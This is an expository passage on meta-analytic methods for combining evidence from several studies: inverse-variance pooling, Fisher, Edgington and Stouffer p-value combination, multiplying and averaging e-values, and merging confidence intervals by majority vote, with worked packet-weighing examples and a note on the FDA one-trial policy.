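The FDA's one-trial policy may change less in practice than the announcement suggests. In 2024, 69.4% of the new drugs that the FDA approved had the support of only one trial, and the average number of studies per approval had fallen to 1.39, from 3.41 in 2016 (Kaplan 2026, *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*). Steven Grossman, a consultant quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, thinks the main change is that the agency now has to explain why it wants two trials, whereas companies used to have to explain why one was enough.

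### Pooling the estimates

The best way to combine studies of the same quantity is to pool their data. If the data are unavailable, an estimate *x* and a standard error *s* from each study are usually enough. The analyst weights each estimate by 1/*s*², so that precise studies count for more:

$$\text{pooled estimate} = \frac{\sum x_i/s_i^2}{\sum 1/s_i^2} \qquad\qquad \text{pooled standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum 1/s_i^2}}$$

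Suppose one inspector weighs 25 packets and finds an average of 504 g, with a standard error of 2 g. Another weighs 100 packets from the same machine and finds an average of 502 g, with a standard error of 1 g. The inverse-variance weights are 0.25 and 1, which give a pooled estimate of 502.4 g with a standard error of 0.89 g. This estimate is exactly the average of all 125 packets, so pooling the two averages loses no information about the overall average. Each inspector's result is 2 standard errors above 500 g, and the pooled result is 2.7 standard errors above.

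A reader can do the same with published confidence intervals, because the estimate is the midpoint of a 95% interval and the standard error is half its width divided by 1.96. Gelman and Stern's two studies have intervals of 5.4 to 44.6 and −9.6 to 29.6, and the pooled interval is 3.6 to 31.4. A reader who knew only that one result was significant and the other was not could not have calculated the pooled interval.

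The method assumes that all the studies estimate the same number. If a drug works well in one population and not at all in another, the pooled estimate describes neither population. Cazzola and colleagues add that pooling makes an estimate more precise but does not test whether the effect holds under different conditions.

### Combining p-values

When the estimates are not comparable, for example because one study measured pain and another measured days in hospital, researchers may still be able to combine the studies' p-values.

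Multiplying two p-values does not give a valid p-value. Two studies with p-values of 0.5 are entirely ordinary, but the product is 0.25. Fisher's method corrects for this by asking how often two studies would have a product as small as the one observed. If the null hypothesis is true in both studies, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For a product of at most *q*, either the first p-value is itself at most *q*, or it is some larger number *p* and the second is at most *q*/*p*. Adding up these cases gives

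$$P(p_1 p_2 \le q) = q + \int_q^1 \frac{q}{p}\, dp = q\,(1 - \ln q)$$

If two studies each have a p-value of 0.08, neither is significant at the 5% level. The product of their p-values is 0.0064, which gives a combined p-value of 0.039, so the pooled result is significant at that level.

Another rule, Edgington's method, adds the p-values. We can plot two p-values as a point in a square with sides of length 1, and if the drug is useless, the point is equally likely to fall anywhere in the square. The points whose p-values add up to at most *s* form a triangle with an area of *s*²/2, which is the combined p-value when *s* is at most 1. For an error rate of 0.000625, the sum has to be at most about 0.035. The two-trial rule accepts the points in a square with sides of 0.025, which also has an area of 0.000625.

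The table applies four rules to drugs A and B. A drug passes if its combined p-value is at most 0.000625, a threshold chosen to match the two-trial rule. The last column gives the highest possible probability of passing if the drug works in only one of the two trials.

| Rule | Drug A (2.0 and 2.0) | Drug B (1.9 and 4.0) | Passing if the drug works in only one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-trial rule | 0.00052 (pass) | 0.00082 (fail) | at most 2.5% |
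| Edgington: add the p-values | 0.00104 (fail) | 0.00041 (pass) | at most 3.5% |
| Stouffer: add the standardised results | 0.00234 (fail) | 0.00002 (pass) | up to 100% |
| Fisher: multiply the p-values | 0.00443 (fail) | 0.00001 (pass) | up to 100% |

Stouffer's method is the pooled test from the previous section on the two-trial rule. With Stouffer's or Fisher's method, one trial with strong enough evidence can lead to rejection whatever the other trial's result, so rejection means only that the drug had an effect in at least one trial. Held tentatively recommends Edgington's method as a compromise. When each trial has 90% power, Edgington's method has an 84% chance of passing a drug that works, compared with 81% for the two-trial rule.

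All four rules require the studies to be independent. If two analysts test the same data and both get a p-value of 0.08, Fisher's method still gives 0.039, even though the second analysis adds no evidence. When the dependence between two p-values is unknown, a safe combined p-value is the larger of the two, here 0.08.

A combination rule can also give an estimate. *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2025) applies the two-trial rule to every possible effect size, just as Neyman built intervals from tests. The resulting estimate can be higher than either trial's. If both trials estimate an effect of 20 with a standard error of 10, the combined median estimate is about 25.5. When the trials are equally precise, the rule depends only on the weaker result, which is usually below the true effect, so the estimate includes an upward correction. Over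 many pairs of trials, the corrected estimate is still slightly too low on average.

### Multiplying e-values

Combining p-values requires a formula that depends on the number of studies. E-values are simpler to combine. They average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so an e-value of 20 or more then occurs at most 5% of the time. If such values were more frequent, they alone would bring the average above 1. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis when the e-value is at least 20 therefore rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

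The likelihood ratio is an e-value when both hypotheses are simple. To find its average under the null hypothesis, we weight each sample's ratio *f*₁/*f*₀ by its probability *f*₀. The *f*₀ cancels, leaving the sum of *f*₁ over all samples, which is 1.

If two e-values are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, which is at most 1. The product is therefore an e-value too, and the same threshold applies. The manager's 25 packets with an average of 504 g gave a likelihood ratio of about 6.5 in favour of 505 g, well below the threshold of 20. If she weighs another 25 packets and they also average 504 g, the product is 6.5 × 6.5, or about 42, and she can reject the null hypothesis. She would get the same ratio by treating the 50 packets as one sample.

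She may decide to weigh the second sample because the first looked promising, just as she may check the likelihood ratio after every packet. The guarantee holds as long as each new e-value has an average of at most 1 given the earlier results. The product must also include disappointing results. If the second sample had averaged 502 g, its likelihood ratio would have been about 0.54, and the product would have fallen to 3.5.

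This freedom reduces power. An e-value of 42 guarantees an error rate of at most 1/42, or about 0.024, while the ordinary one-sided p-value for 50 packets averaging 504 g is 0.0023. The e-value also depends on the alternative she chose, here 505 g. Suppose the machine overfills by only 1 g and she collects forty samples of 25 packets, which average 501 g overall. That average is more than three standard errors above 500 g, so a pooled test would reject. But it is closer to 500 g than to 505 g, so the forty e-values multiply to practically zero. She could guard against this by averaging e-values computed for several alternatives.

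An average of e-values is always an e-value, even if they depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum does not depend on how its terms are related. Two analysts who each get an e-value of 6.5 from the same packets can therefore report 6.5 together. If they multiplied their e-values, they would count the same evidence twice and wrongly reject the hypothesis.

### Merging intervals by majority vote

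Sometimes only confidence intervals are available, and nobody knows how they depend on each other. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes such a case, in which several analysts apply different methods to the same data and each report one interval.

Keeping every value that appears in at least one interval is safe but gives a very wide result. Keeping only the values that appear in all of them gives a narrow one, but with five 95% intervals, the coverage could be as low as 75%. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, study the rule of keeping every value that more than half of the intervals contain. Suppose five analysts report these intervals for a machine's mean, in grams:

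499 to 506, 500 to 508, 501 to 507, 502 to 509, 503 to 511

The values that lie in at least three of the five intervals run from 501 g to 508 g, and those that lie in all five run from 503 g to 506 g.

The majority's interval can be wrong up to about twice as often as a single interval. If the five analysts repeat this for 1,000 machines, they produce 5,000 intervals, of which about 250 are wrong. The majority misses the true mean only if at least three of the five intervals for that machine are wrong, so the 250 wrong intervals can make the majority wrong for at most 83 machines, or 8.3%. With more analysts, the majority can be wrong when little more than half of the intervals are, and the limit approaches 10%.

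Gasparin and Ramdas note that the proof is an argument about e-values. Each 95% interval gives a proposed value an e-value of 20 if it excludes the value and 0 if it includes it. The true value's e-value is 1 on average, because the interval excludes it 5% of the time. If at least half of the intervals exclude a value, its e-values average at least 10 across the intervals, which happens to the true value at most one time in ten.

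The error rate reaches the 8.3% limit if errors always come in groups of exactly three. If the five analysts always report identical intervals, the error rate is 5%. If the intervals are independent, it is only about 0.1%. In that case, the analysts could keep only the values that appear in at least four intervals and have about 98% coverage. If they don't know whether the intervals are independent, they can guarantee 95% coverage by starting from 97.5% intervals and keeping the values that appear in at least three.

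The analysts can also draw a random number between 0 and 1 and keep the values that appear in more than that fraction of the intervals. The coverage is then at least 95%, however the intervals depend on one another. But someone could repeat the draw until she liked the result, so Gasparin and Ramdas recommend this only for automated systems. They also offer an improvement that keeps the 90% guarantee. The analysts count the intervals one at a time in a random order and keep only the values that appear in more than half of the intervals counted so far, at every step. This set is never larger than the one from an ordinary majority vote.

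Merging confidence intervals by majority vote does not make them much narrower. If an odd number of analysts report intervals of equal width that all overlap, the merged interval is the one with the middle midpoint, so it is as wide as the others. Pooling ten independent studies of equal size would give an interval about a third as wide as each study's own, so majority voting is a poor substitute for pooling such studies. If the ten inspectors who weighed eight packets each had reported 95% intervals and merged them by vote, the result would have excluded 500 g only about 15% of the time.
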